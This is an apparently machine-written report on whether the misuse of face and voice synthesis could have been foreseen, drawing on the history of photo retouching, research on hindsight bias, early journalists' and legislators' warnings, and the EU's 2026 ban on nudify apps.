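# Could researchers have foreseen the misuse of synthetic media? Warnings in early face and voice synthesis research, and what they imply for AI

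## What went wrong with synthetic media, and what it means to foresee it

Synthetic media are images, video or sound of people or events that a computer has generated or altered so that they pass as recordings. Deepfakes, the best-known kind, are made with deep neural networks (programs that learn a task from large numbers of examples) and usually show a real person. The word "deepfake" dates from late 2017, but researchers in computer graphics and speech processing were already fitting new words to filmed mouths, and turning one speaker's voice into another's, in the late 1990s. According to History of Information's *Video Rewrite, Origins of Deepfakes*, the inventors of Video Rewrite, a 1997 program that re-synchronised a speaker's lips to a new soundtrack, intended it for film dubbing.

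Some twenty years later, people were using the successors of such programs to make sexual pictures of women who had never posed for them, to trick company employees into sending money to thieves, and to show a president surrendering while he was still fighting the war. We can't settle whether the researchers could have foreseen this until we specify what they would have had to foresee and who else could have foreseen it.

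### What the techniques take in and put out

Face swapping uses pictures of one person to replace another person's face in a picture or video. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as transferring the identity of one face to another image while keeping pose, expression, lighting and background the same. The everyday use is the joke clip. Farid (2022), in *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes*, mentions one in which Nicolas Cage replaces Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music*.

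Facial reenactment alters footage or a photograph of a person so that her expressions or mouth movements match another input, which may be another person's filmed face, a sound track or a piece of text. *Face Deepfakes* (Fernando, Priyasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video call in which a still photograph of the caller, well dressed, moves and talks in place of live video. Unlike a face swap, which keeps the movements but changes who is in the scene, reenactment changes what the same person seems to do or say. Video Rewrite was an early example of reenactment that changed only the mouth.

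Voice conversion turns a recording of one person speaking into the same sentence in someone else's voice. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes a benign use, voice anonymisation, which applies much the same methods but gives the recording an invented speaker's voice. This lets people leave spoken messages without revealing who they are.

Voice cloning usually takes a typed sentence and a sample of someone's speech, and produces audio of that person saying the sentence, even if he never said it. King thinks the speech researcher Yamagishi and his collaborators probably coined the term, in 2012 work on synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. The everyday use is still close to that. The actor Val Kilmer lost his natural voice after throat cancer surgery, and a British firm rebuilt it from 30 minutes of recordings so that he could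 type a sentence and hear it in something like his own voice.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) distinguishes voice conversion, which transforms an existing utterance, from voice cloning, which adapts quickly to a new voice, often from a few reference recordings. Some systems now do both. For a scammer the difference is mostly practical, since conversion needs someone to perform the speech and cloning needs only a script.

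### Three kinds of misuse

Non-consensual intimate imagery is sexual pictures or video of a person, real or faked, made or shared without that person's consent. It includes the face swaps that a Reddit user posted in 2017 and the pictures made by "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a picture of her naked. In fraud by imitation, a thief fakes the voice or face of someone the victim trusts, typically to make an employee transfer money. Political deception covers fake recordings of public figures. It also covers dismissing a genuine recording as fake, which the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend.

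Siwei Lyu, writing for the University at Buffalo (2026), gave much the same list of harms that deepfakes had already caused: misinformation, targeted harassment and financial scams. Farid adds invented faces on LinkedIn sales accounts and the prospect of synthetic images in biomedical papers. The techniques also don't match the harms one to one. A nudify app keeps the face and invents the body, so it is neither a face swap nor a reenactment, and someone who had worked through every abuse of face swapping in 2004 could still have missed it.

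### What there was to foresee

Foreseeing that some misuse was possible was easy and deserves little credit. Farid traces doctored photographs back to the 1860s, and in the 1930s Stalin had colleagues who had fallen out of favor airbrushed out of pictures. Anyone who knew that history could have predicted in 1997 that a better tool for altering film would also be used to deceive people, but that prediction, though correct, would have been too general for anyone to act on.

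The form of the misuse is harder to predict. In July 1985 Brand, Kelly and Kinney opened an article on digital retouching, in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, with an imaginary lawyer. He tells a judge that a photograph of his client in a motel bedroom with a woman other than his wife proves nothing, because a retoucher could have made it. Brand also recalls telling a state official that the magazine could publish a photograph of him as compromising as anyone could imagine. So the article described compromising fakes, and also the liar's dividend, decades before it had a name. (Farid's example of the liar's dividend is from 2017, when Donald Trump claimed that the *Access Hollywood* recording, for which he had apologised a year earlier, was fake.) But neither scene has a private woman as its target. One is about a rich husband, who may well be guilty, and the other a politician. The lawyer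 attacks the value of photographs as evidence, and he puts the price of one fake at a few thousand dollars.

Much of the alarm in 2018, when deepfakes already existed, was also about the wrong form of misuse. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) reports that fakes of politicians had so far fallen short of the fears about them. The most common deepfakes were sexual face swaps, which were not convincing anyone that the actresses had taken part. The assessment of political fakes applies only to early 2023, but the point about sexual videos has lasted better, because a woman whose face a stranger has put into pornography suffers whether or not any viewer believes it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans AI systems for making such material, follows the same logic by counting a depiction as realistic if the face, voice or body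 is credible, however unlikely the setting. A forecaster who looked only for situations in which people might be fooled would have missed this harm.

Warnings can also get the timing wrong. *Photographs that lie* quotes George Wedding, director of photography at *The Sacramento Bee*, who warned at the end of the 1980s that the photograph as a record of fact might be gone "in three or four years". Newspapers continued to print photographs after that, and courts continued to admit them as evidence.

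Scale may have been the hardest part to foresee, because it depended on things outside the laboratory. Farid argues that making someone appear to say what they never said is not fundamentally new. In his view, what changed was that ordinary people gained tools that only film studios and states had possessed, along with social networks that spread the results at once. A researcher working on talking faces in 1997 would have had to predict cheap computing, free code and those networks, all of which were outside her subject. Still, the direction was visible by 1985, when Kinney's article pointed to inexpensive equipment that brought image manipulation to home computers.

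How much of this a forecast needs to include depends on who will use it. A legislator drafting a statute needs to know what form the misuse will take and whom it will harm, but not when it will happen. A laboratory deciding whether to release its code mainly needs some idea of the scale of misuse.

### Did, could, should, and could have prevented

To show that researchers *did* foresee the misuse, we need warnings, meaning dated statements, made before the event, that a technique could do a named harm. Speech research has a clear case. King recounts that early in the development of one statistical method of speech synthesis, researchers realised that its output could defeat automatic speaker verification, the software that checks a caller's identity by voice, because the generator and the checker relied on very similar models. They began to build countermeasures, and that work continues.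 However, they foresaw an attack on a machine, while the thieves in the first well-known voice frauds fooled human employees. It is harder to tell what researchers foresaw when they wrote nothing about misuse, because they may never have thought of it or may have judged that a technical paper was no place to discuss it.

Whether researchers could have foreseen the misuse of synthetic media depends on what was knowable at the time. The best evidence comes from contemporaries who did warn of it, since they didn't know what would happen either. Hindsight makes the misuse look easier to predict than it was, so a fair assessment of a warning considers which harm it named, who would do it to whom, by what technical means, when, and how likely or how large the harm would be.

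What people could foresee also differed from group to group. Researchers who develop a method know better than anyone what it will soon be able to do, but few of them have studied harassment or fraud. Their reviewers and funders see many projects side by side and can ask questions that a single team has no reason to ask itself, although reviewers see the work only once the method exists. Journalists had a different view in 1985 because magazines were among the first users of the retouching machines. Legislators can compel people, but they tend to act on harm that has already happened. Virginia had a law against "revenge porn" from 2014 and extended it to faked pictures in 2019, after deepfakes had appeared. The people likely to be targeted may know the offenders best. Much of the knowledge needed for a good forecast of sexual deepfakes probably existed by 2014, but it was split between people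 who studied abuse and people who studied graphics.

Saying that researchers *should* have foreseen misuse, and not only that they could have, implies that they had a duty. The European Union now has a legal version of such a duty. It bans companies from putting an AI system on the market if the system's purpose is to make non-consensual intimate material, or if the system makes such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and lacks adequate safeguards. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that the second condition applies only where the outcome requires no significant technical modification, and that the highest fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company can test for such an outcome by trying to make its own product generate the material. The ban does not cover developing the underlying capability,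 so a similar standard would not have applied to the researchers who wrote the papers of the 1990s, whose programs other people had to rebuild several times before anyone could abuse them at scale. Whether those researchers had a moral duty to look further is a separate question, which depends on how much effort it would have taken and how much they could have done with the answer.

The last claim, *could have prevented*, does not follow from any of the others. The maker of DeepNude, a $50 app that generated fake nude images, withdrew it shortly after its release in 2019 because of criticism, but copycats quickly replaced it. Although the misuse was already visible by then, the European ban took until 2026. *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (Brussels Signal, 2026) linked the ban to worldwide outrage that year over sexual images from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.

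A forecast can be useful even if it doesn't stop the event. Early in the Russian invasion of 2022, President Zelenskyy of Ukraine warned that Russia would fake a video of him surrendering. He was right about the harm, the culprit, the victim and the method, and roughly right about the date. The video appeared a few weeks later. Farid attributes its quick failure partly to the warning and partly to the crude workmanship. But Zelenskyy was looking weeks ahead at a technique that already existed, while researchers in 1997 would have had to look ahead twenty years.

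### Timeline, 1985 to December 2026

Most of the dates up to 2022 come from Farid and King. The last two European dates come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

- July 1985: Brand, Kelly and Kinney argue that digital retouching ends the photograph's standing as evidence.
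- 1997: Bregler, Covell and Slaney publish Video Rewrite.
- 1998: Stylianou and colleagues publish a statistical method of voice conversion.
- 2004: Blanz and colleagues swap faces in still pictures with a 3D face model and some handwork.
- 2008: Kelly extends the 1985 argument to film in *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything*.
- 2012: Yamagishi and colleagues describe synthetic voices for patients, the probable origin of the term "voice cloning".
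- 2016: Face2Face transfers one person's expressions to another's video in real time, and DeepMind's WaveNet produces highly realistic speech.
- 2017: Researchers lip-sync Barack Obama to any sound track; a Reddit user's sexual face swaps give deepfakes their name.
- 2018: The film-maker Jordan Peele voices a fake Obama to warn the public about deepfakes.
- 2019: DeepNude appears, and thieves with a synthetic voice take $243,000 from a company in Britain.
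- 2020: A synthetic voice helps thieves to take $35 million from a bank in the United Arab Emirates.
- 2022: A fake video shows Zelenskyy surrendering.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- 8 July 2026: The European Union adopts the amendment that bans nudify systems.
- 2 August 2026: European rules that require labels on deepfakes start to apply.
- 2 December 2026: The ban on nudify systems takes effect.

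## Hindsight bias and a fair test of past foresight

Anyone reading a 1997 face-animation paper today knows about deepfakes, which makes it harder to judge what its writers could have foreseen. Psychologists call this problem hindsight bias. People who know an outcome tend to overrate how predictable it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three forms of it. People misremember their own earlier forecasts, come to think the outcome had to happen, or come to think they could have foreseen it themselves. An outside critic is prone to the last two, and a researcher looking back on her own work may also misremember what she expected.

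### Experiments on knowing the outcome

Baruch Fischhoff, then a doctoral student in Jerusalem, ran the founding experiments on hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes how he gave students a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage could support several endings, because the Gurkhas were few but brave and fought on ground that suited them, and the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. One group of twenty students read only this passage and estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had really happened. The outcome was different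 for each group, so three of the four read something false.

Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students gave a Gurkha victory, which never took place, a 21.3% chance when they did not know the ending and 38.4% when told it had happened. Fischhoff ran the same test with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people rated an outcome as more likely when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

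The ending also changed which facts the students thought important. Those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the sentence about the officers' caution at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who knew no ending. Similarly, a reader who has seen a deepfake may give more weight to a remark about forgery in an old graphics paper.

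Fischhoff tested whether people can set aside what they know. He told a new set of students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. The average gap shrank only to 9.2 points. He asked others who knew the ending to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know it, had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither reduction was statistically significant. A critic who says that the researchers of 1997 must have seen the misuse coming is also guessing the judgments of people who did not know the outcome.

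In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested how well people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972, Israeli students estimated the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Two weeks to six months later, the experimenters asked the students, without warning, to recall their estimates and then mark which events they thought had happened. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher odds than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was much weaker for events they thought had not happened, with 57% tending to remember giving lower odds than they had.

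The students had met real surprises. By their own account, 10% of the events they had given a 0% chance took place, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. In their memories, such surprises almost disappeared. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which discusses the same study, adds that intelligence analysts rarely appear very surprised by events they are following. This is why this test counts only dated warnings. An interview in which a retired engineer recalls that everyone in the laboratory worried about forgery is weak evidence, even if she is honest.

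### How large the effect is

Hindsight bias is moderate in size. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and overrating its likelihood, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a gap of 0.39 standard deviations between the estimates of people who knew the outcome and those who didn't. The results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a gap of about 0.35. If estimates follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who don't. Both teams found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for other material, so the bias may be smaller when people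 judge old research papers, which have little in common with almanac questions.

Recent replications disagree more than the older literature would suggest. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), by Chen and colleagues, reports a very close repetition of Fischhoff's experiment on ignoring the outcome. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists it as a success on the page *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, with 890 participants and a gap of 0.60. Another page, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, lists a second success by the same team, with 608 participants and a gap of 0.40, for a 1977 experiment on how people react to the results of scientific studies. But *Hindsight Bias* (2025), by Seda and colleagues, repeated the 1975 experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled gap of only 0.12. The atlas has one more failure, from 2024,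 but the wording of its reported result nearly matches the Brazilian team's, so the two may share a sample.

The three forms of the bias also do not always occur together. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their forecasts shifted 7.2 points towards the outcome, while their ratings of how foreseeable it was fell by 12.6 points.

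Hindsight bias seems to be real on average, but nobody can assume that a particular judge has it, and it can't explain every claim that a harm was predictable. A shift of ten points won't turn a harm that nobody could have imagined into one that everybody expected. But it can move a judge's estimate across a threshold, and questions of blame usually involve one.

### Blaming a city for a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested for hindsight bias with a threshold they set themselves. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about the city of Duluth, which had built a drawbridge over a river. Ice or a loose boat lodged under the bridge in winter might make the river flood. An operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1,000,000 of damage. American courts often describe reasonable care by a formula from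 Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The city should therefore hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

Witnesses gave the students evidence for their estimates. The river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. A retired dock inspector thought that boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years.

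One group heard this as a planning hearing, before any flood, and 24% (6 of 25) voted to hire the operator. A second group heard the same evidence as a trial, after a barge had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it decided, but 57.7% (15 of 26) found the city negligent for not hiring the operator.

The experiment has weak points. The participants were students who decided alone, whereas juries deliberate. A trial also invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning hearing does not, which might explain part of the gap between foresight and hindsight. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that the error could lie in foresight, if people underrate disasters that have not happened yet. The experiment can't establish which judgment is more accurate, so the researchers of the 1990s may have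 been too relaxed even if their critics now are too harsh.

Self-interest can also distort hindsight. Roese and Vohs report a proposed explanation for some conflicting results: people who feel they had control over a bad outcome tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen. If so, the inventors of a technique will understate how foreseeable its abuse was, and commentators will overstate it.

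### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier attempts to remove the bias by asking people to try harder, rewarding accurate answers or explaining the bias to them, and none had worked. In their own experiment, a third group heard the trial with an added instruction from the judge to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. In that group, 56.0% found the city negligent, practically the same as the 57.7% without the instruction. Guilbault and colleagues likewise found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. However, *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reports promising results for an instruction to jurors.

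The method with the best record of reducing hindsight bias is to have people argue for outcomes that did not happen. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 experiment in which physicians read about a patient's symptoms and learned the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason why each competing diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that their own instruction failed because the students only had to imagine alternatives, while people in the successful experiments had to state reasons or list facts. Roese and Vohs advise stopping at two or three alternatives, because someone who struggles to think of a tenth may take the struggle as a sign that the real outcome was inevitable.

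It may also help to ask the same person for both judgements. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who first judged an outcome with hindsight gave it 58.85% on average, then lowered this to 49.22% when asked to judge it from foresight. This drop of almost ten points is about the size of the usual bias. Expertise is less certain to help. The 1991 analysis linked it to a smaller bias, but the 2004 analysis, which defined expertise more strictly, found no connection.

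Someone judging Video Rewrite could therefore begin by writing down two or three ways its successors might have stayed harmless. The equipment might have remained too expensive for anyone but film studios, or forgers might have kept using actors and ordinary editing because those worked well enough. If these outcomes still look plausible for 1997, the misuse that followed was likely at most, and perhaps only possible.

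Correcting for hindsight bias can go too far, because an outcome is also evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the chance of blue on the fifth draw is 50%. The fifth ball is blue, which is a good reason to raise one's estimate of how much blue the urn holds. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the chance of blue on the next draw is now four in seven, or about 57%. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, similarly criticises courts for only sometimes recognising that an outcome may bear on how probable it was beforehand. The misuse of face swapping is likewise some evidence that the risk was always substantial, but a single outcome isn't enough to change the judgement from "possible" to "obvious".

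### Searching only for the warnings that came true

A historian who avoids these problems and judges each old document perfectly can still go wrong in how she finds the documents. If she starts from deepfakes and looks back for people who predicted them, she will collect the successful predictions. She won't come across the warnings about inventions that turned out harmless, because nobody has a reason to look them up, and she is unlikely to count the papers that contained no warning. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney on the same habit in history-writing of giving prominence to the forces that won and pushing those that lost into the background.

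Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor is the classic study of the problem. In *Hindsight bias*, a later introduction to his early work, Fischhoff writes that the book strongly influenced him, and that it showed how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals. The signals existed, but they were mixed in with many other reports that pointed elsewhere or nowhere, which Wohlstetter called "noise". "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote, but before the event it has conflicting meanings. She concluded that no method will provide certainty and that plans have to work without it.

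Suppose that researchers published 200 new techniques in some period, that people later misused 20 of them, and that someone had published a warning about 60 of the 200. If the writers of the warnings had picked those 60 techniques at random, on average 6 of the 20 misused techniques would still have had a warning, and the chance that at least one did would be above 99.9%. A historian who finds one correct warning, or even six, has therefore learned nothing about whether anyone could tell dangerous techniques from harmless ones.

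Now imagine that the writers had real insight, and that their warnings covered 15 of the 20.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later misuse | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| No misuse | 45 | 135 | 180 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

A historian who looks only at the top row will correctly report that people foresaw three-quarters of the misuse, but a research funder at the time would have had to read down the columns. Of the 60 techniques with a warning, 15 led to misuse, or 25%, compared with 10% of all techniques and under 4% of those without a warning. The warnings were therefore informative, but three out of four were false alarms. By Hand's formula, a precaution that would have prevented the whole harm was worth taking if it cost less than a quarter of that harm. Some precautions meet that test, but others, such as abandoning a line of research, usually do not. The funder would also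 have had to take the precaution for all 60 techniques, including the 45 that did not lead to misuse.

The figures are worse if vague warnings were counted as successes. Suppose that in 10 of the 15 successes, the writer had predicted one harm and a different one occurred. Then only 5 of the 60 writers, about 8%, had named what people needed to guard against. Warnings can look much better when a historian matches them loosely with events.

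Nobody has listed every technique of the 1990s that might have been dangerous, and false alarms are harder to count than correct warnings because harms that never happened don't appear in news reports. Even a rough count of papers that gave no warning and predictions that proved wrong, from the same years, is better than none.

### Five questions for a warning

Fischhoff could compare students who knew the outcome with a group that did not. For deepfakes, that comparison group has disappeared, because nearly every adult able to judge the old papers knows what followed. The closest substitute is to grade what people wrote beforehand, using rules that do not depend on the outcome. Five questions cover what a reader would have needed to know to act.

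1. Which harm? "Misuse" and "deception" are not enough, because almost any recording technology allows both. The writer has to describe the harm so that people could recognise it when it came.
2. Who does it to whom? A government that fakes an enemy's president and a schoolboy who fakes a classmate call for different laws and different defences.
3. By what technical route? This connects the harm with the work of particular researchers. A prediction that someone would forge pictures by hand gave a speech laboratory no reason to change its plans.
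4. When? A prediction without any date or condition can never fail. A rough range will do, and so will a condition such as "once a home computer can run it".
5. How likely, or how large? Without some answer a reader can't weigh the warning against the cost of a precaution, or against the other warnings of the same year.

Each answer should get two marks, one for whether the writer gave it and one for whether it was right. A grader should first mark what the original text contains and only then compare it with later events, because someone who starts from the events will read precision into vague phrases. Adding the marks into one score would hide too much, since a writer who named the right harm but the wrong decade could still have helped a legislator.

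Suppose an engineer wrote in 1995 that within ten years thieves would phone company employees in a computer copy of their manager's voice and order payments, at first in a few cases a year. She has answered all five questions. She is right about the harm, the people and the route, and fairly right about the early scale, but her date is fourteen years too early because the first well-known case came in 2019. A colleague who wrote in the same year that computer speech "may have serious social consequences" has answered none of the questions, and he earns no credit for being right because nothing that happened later could have proved him wrong. In 2022, the Ukrainian government answered at least four of the questions when it forecast a fake Zelenskyy surrender.

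The same questions apply to false alarms. A precise prediction that failed is more useful to a historian than a vague one that came true, because it shows what a well-informed person expected at the time and how wrong that person could be.

### What would count against foreseeability

The strongest evidence that people could not have foreseen a misuse would be a serious attempt to foresee it that failed. If specialists in the 1990s tried to list the abuses of a technique and left out the one that later occurred, then people with the relevant knowledge and a reason to look did not find it. A technical paper that doesn't mention misuse is much weaker evidence. It is a little more informative if it lists applications such as film dubbing and games but no abuses, since its writers at least considered uses.

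Equally precise warnings about harms that never came would also count against foreseeability, as in the example with random warnings. So would evidence that the harm depended on a later invention nobody had in mind, because a forecaster can't describe how an unknown method would lead to harm. That second argument fails if the harm only had to wait for faster computers or cheaper storage, which people in the field already expected.

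The case for foreseeability, on the other hand, is good if several writers independently named the same harm, the same victims and roughly the same route, and if their comparable predictions did not mostly fail. It also matters who the writers were and who could have read them. A magazine writer's correct prediction shows that an outsider could reach it from public knowledge, but it doesn't show whether a speech engineer ever saw the article. The answer may also differ between the five questions. Someone in 1997 could have had good grounds to predict a harm and its victims but none to predict when it would happen.

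## Warnings from journalists and legislators about faked pictures, 1985 to 2002

When Video Rewrite came out in 1997, American journalists had been writing about computer-faked pictures for twelve years, and Congress had just banned one kind. Anyone who wondered how people might abuse a synthetic face could have found plenty to read. Much of that writing correctly predicted the harm but not when it would happen.

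### Retouched photographs, 1985 to 1993

When Brand and colleagues wrote about digital retouching in 1985, publishers did not admit to using it. Kelly recalled in *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything* that it required a special computer and a paid operator, so publishers used it mostly for fashion pictures and magazine covers. A few years later, manufacturers were demonstrating their machines in public. J. D. Lasica, the journalist who wrote *Photographs that lie*, attended a slide show by the manufacturer Scitex that included a faked picture of the actress Joan Collins sitting on President Reagan's lap. The audience asked a dozen or so questions about what the machine could do before someone asked about abuse, and the Scitex representative answered, "That's up to you."

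Lasica reported more specific fears. John Goodell, a computer graphics consultant, imagined Soviet spies or terrorists broadcasting a false bulletin about a nuclear attack, read by "a synthetic Dan Rather" (the CBS newsreader). Don Tomlinson, a professor at Texas A&M University, thought that a television journalist under pressure for ratings might invent a shark off a crowded beach. Lasica asked what a newspaper should do if a photograph turned up showing Kitty Dukakis, whose husband ran for president in 1988, burning the flag as a student. He also noted that a Scitex system cost between $300,000 and $2 million, but software with some of the same functions already ran on an $8,000 personal computer.

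They were poor at predicting dates. Goodell promised a new show starring the dead actor Clark Gable within ten years, and George Wedding said the photograph would cease to be a record of fact in three or four years. Lasica judged the timing better than the people he interviewed, since he thought a terrorist takeover of the airwaves would not be a great worry for many years.

Books then raised the same alarm. William J. Mitchell gave *The Reconfigured Eye* the subtitle "Visual Truth in the Post-Photographic Era", and Whole Earth Review (1993), which had published the 1985 article, reviewed it. Maynard, in *Hands on Digital*, considers the title mistaken on two counts. He sees no sign that computers have changed how people look at photographs, or that anyone lives after photography any more than after painting. The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*,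 treats the 1985 article and Fred Ritchin's book *After Photography* (2008) as parts of one long panic about trust in pictures.

### Rawlins and fake video

Gregory Rawlins, a computer scientist, extended the warning from photographs to film. In *Moths to the Flame*, a popular book written after *Toy Story* came out in 1995, he observed that realistic fake video was still very expensive but getting cheaper fast. "By decade's end, fake video will be indistinguishable from the real thing," he predicted, adding that it was only a question of money.

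Rawlins also suggested a method, in which film-makers would build "body-maps" of actors that recorded how they spoke, walked and gestured. A computer would then use these to put the actors into scenes they had never played. Facial reenactment later did something similar for faces. Rawlins asked what would become of personhood once anyone could copy a person's movements, but his example was a pirated recording of a ballet master.

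Elsewhere in *Moths to the Flame*, Rawlins called it inevitable that someone would use artificial news for propaganda, and he suggested that governments might keep dead leaders in power by simulating them. Women could already buy a device that disguised their voice on the telephone, and he expected people to want one that made them sound ill when they called in sick. Although he imagined employees using a changed voice to deceive their boss, he did not foresee thieves imitating a boss, as they did in 2019.

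| Warning | Which harm | Who to whom | Route | When | How likely or large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and colleagues, 1985 | Forged evidence, and real evidence dismissed as forged: right | Someone with money, to a rich man or a politician: partly right | Digital retouching: right for photographs | At once, for a few thousand dollars: right | Not given |
| Wedding, late 1980s | Photographs stop being records of fact: wrong | Not given | Digital retouching: right | Three or four years: wrong | "May" |
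| Goodell, late 1980s | False news of an attack or disaster: close | Spies or terrorists, to television viewers: close | Synthetic newsreader: right | Not given | Not given |
| Rawlins, 1990s | Propaganda: right | "Someone somewhere": too vague | Computer-made video: right | By 2000: far too early | "Inevitable" |

The nearest match to Goodell's scenario is the fake surrender of President Zelenskyy in 2022, more than thirty years later. That video was still crude, which also counts against Rawlins's date, although he could reply that it wasn't made on a film studio's budget. All four understood the technique, but neither they nor anyone else Lasica interviewed described a private woman as the victim, because most of them were worried about newspapers, television and politics.

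### Congress and computer-made images of children, 1996

Legislators who dealt with sexual abuse came much closer. In September 1995 Senator Orrin Hatch introduced a bill to close a gap in the law on child pornography. Federal law covered a sexual picture of a child only if a real child had taken part, and prosecutors had to prove this for every picture. Hatch and his allies expected computers to make that impossible. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 16 to 2 to recommend the bill, and its report, *Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1995* (1996), sets out the supporters' reasons.

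According to the report, computer graphics specialists at the US Postal Inspection Service told the committee that an ordinary home computer and off-the-shelf software, costing as little as $50, were enough to edit or "morph" pictures (blend or alter them). In 1985 a single faked picture had cost a few thousand dollars. Kevin Di Gregory, a senior Justice Department official, testified that paedophiles had long made doctored pictures, from crude cutouts to careful collages, but that a close look had always exposed them. Soon, he said, an offender would need only a cheap computer, available software and a photograph of "a neighbor's child" on the way to school.

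Two cases supported him. A Canadian court had convicted a man who used a computer to turn pictures of children from books and catalogues into sexual ones. In California, a man had posed as a social worker, photographed young girls and switched their faces and bodies on his home computer, eight years before Blanz and colleagues published their face swap.

A third case was the 1993 trial of a man named Kimbrough, the first federal trial for importing child pornography by computer. None of the pictures was faked, but his lawyers showed that software could make a photograph of an adult look like one of a child, and argued that the government therefore had to prove that each picture showed a real minor. Their argument resembled that of the imaginary lawyer of 1985, who dismissed a real photograph as a possible fake. Prosecutors defeated Kimbrough's argument by bringing to court some of the magazines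 that the pictures had been scanned from. Di Gregory warned that this would not work for long, because new pictures would have no printed original.

The committee's thirteen findings combined two different harms. The first is to the child in the picture, since an image that puts a child's recognisable face on a body in a sexual scene "can haunt the minor for years to come". The second is to children who are not pictured, because an offender may use the images to arouse himself or to persuade a child that such acts are normal. The committee held that this second harm was the same whether a camera or a computer had made the image, so the bill banned any picture that "appears to be" of a minor in a sexual act, even if the minor did not exist.

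Several senators thought a ban on simulated pictures could not survive in court. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the Supreme Court had allowed states to ban sexual pictures of children even when they were not legally obscene, mainly because of the harm to the children who had to pose. Frederick Schauer, a Harvard professor and the main author of a federal commission's report on pornography, testified that the Court in *Ferber* had considered simulated pictures and explicitly protected them. At least fourteen other constitutional scholars wrote to the committee with the same doubts.

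Russell Feingold, one of the two senators who voted no, predicted that the Court would probably strike the bill down. Paul Simon, the other, agreed and also objected to the mandatory minimum sentences. Joseph Biden voted yes but added a section that covered only pictures altered to show an "identifiable minor". He argued that such pictures hurt a real child, that offenders could use them for blackmail, and that this section would survive if the Court struck down the rest of the law. He also expected years of litigation.

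These legal predictions are the most accurate forecasts in this report. Feingold and Biden named the provision at risk, the court that would decide and the precedent it would use. But their task was easier than Di Gregory's, because a published judgment constrains a court much more than anything constrains the future price and quality of software.

### The Supreme Court's reasons in 2002

By the time Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act in 1996, its definition of child pornography had four parts, which the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography Produced Without an Actual Child* (2003) reproduces. Part A covered pictures of real children in sexual acts, part B pictures that appear to show a minor, part C altered pictures of an identifiable minor, and part D anything advertised as showing a minor. On 16 April 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme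 Court struck down parts B and D. Nobody had asked it to review A or C, but it remarked that altered pictures of real children were closer to the pictures in *Ferber* because they affect real children's interests.

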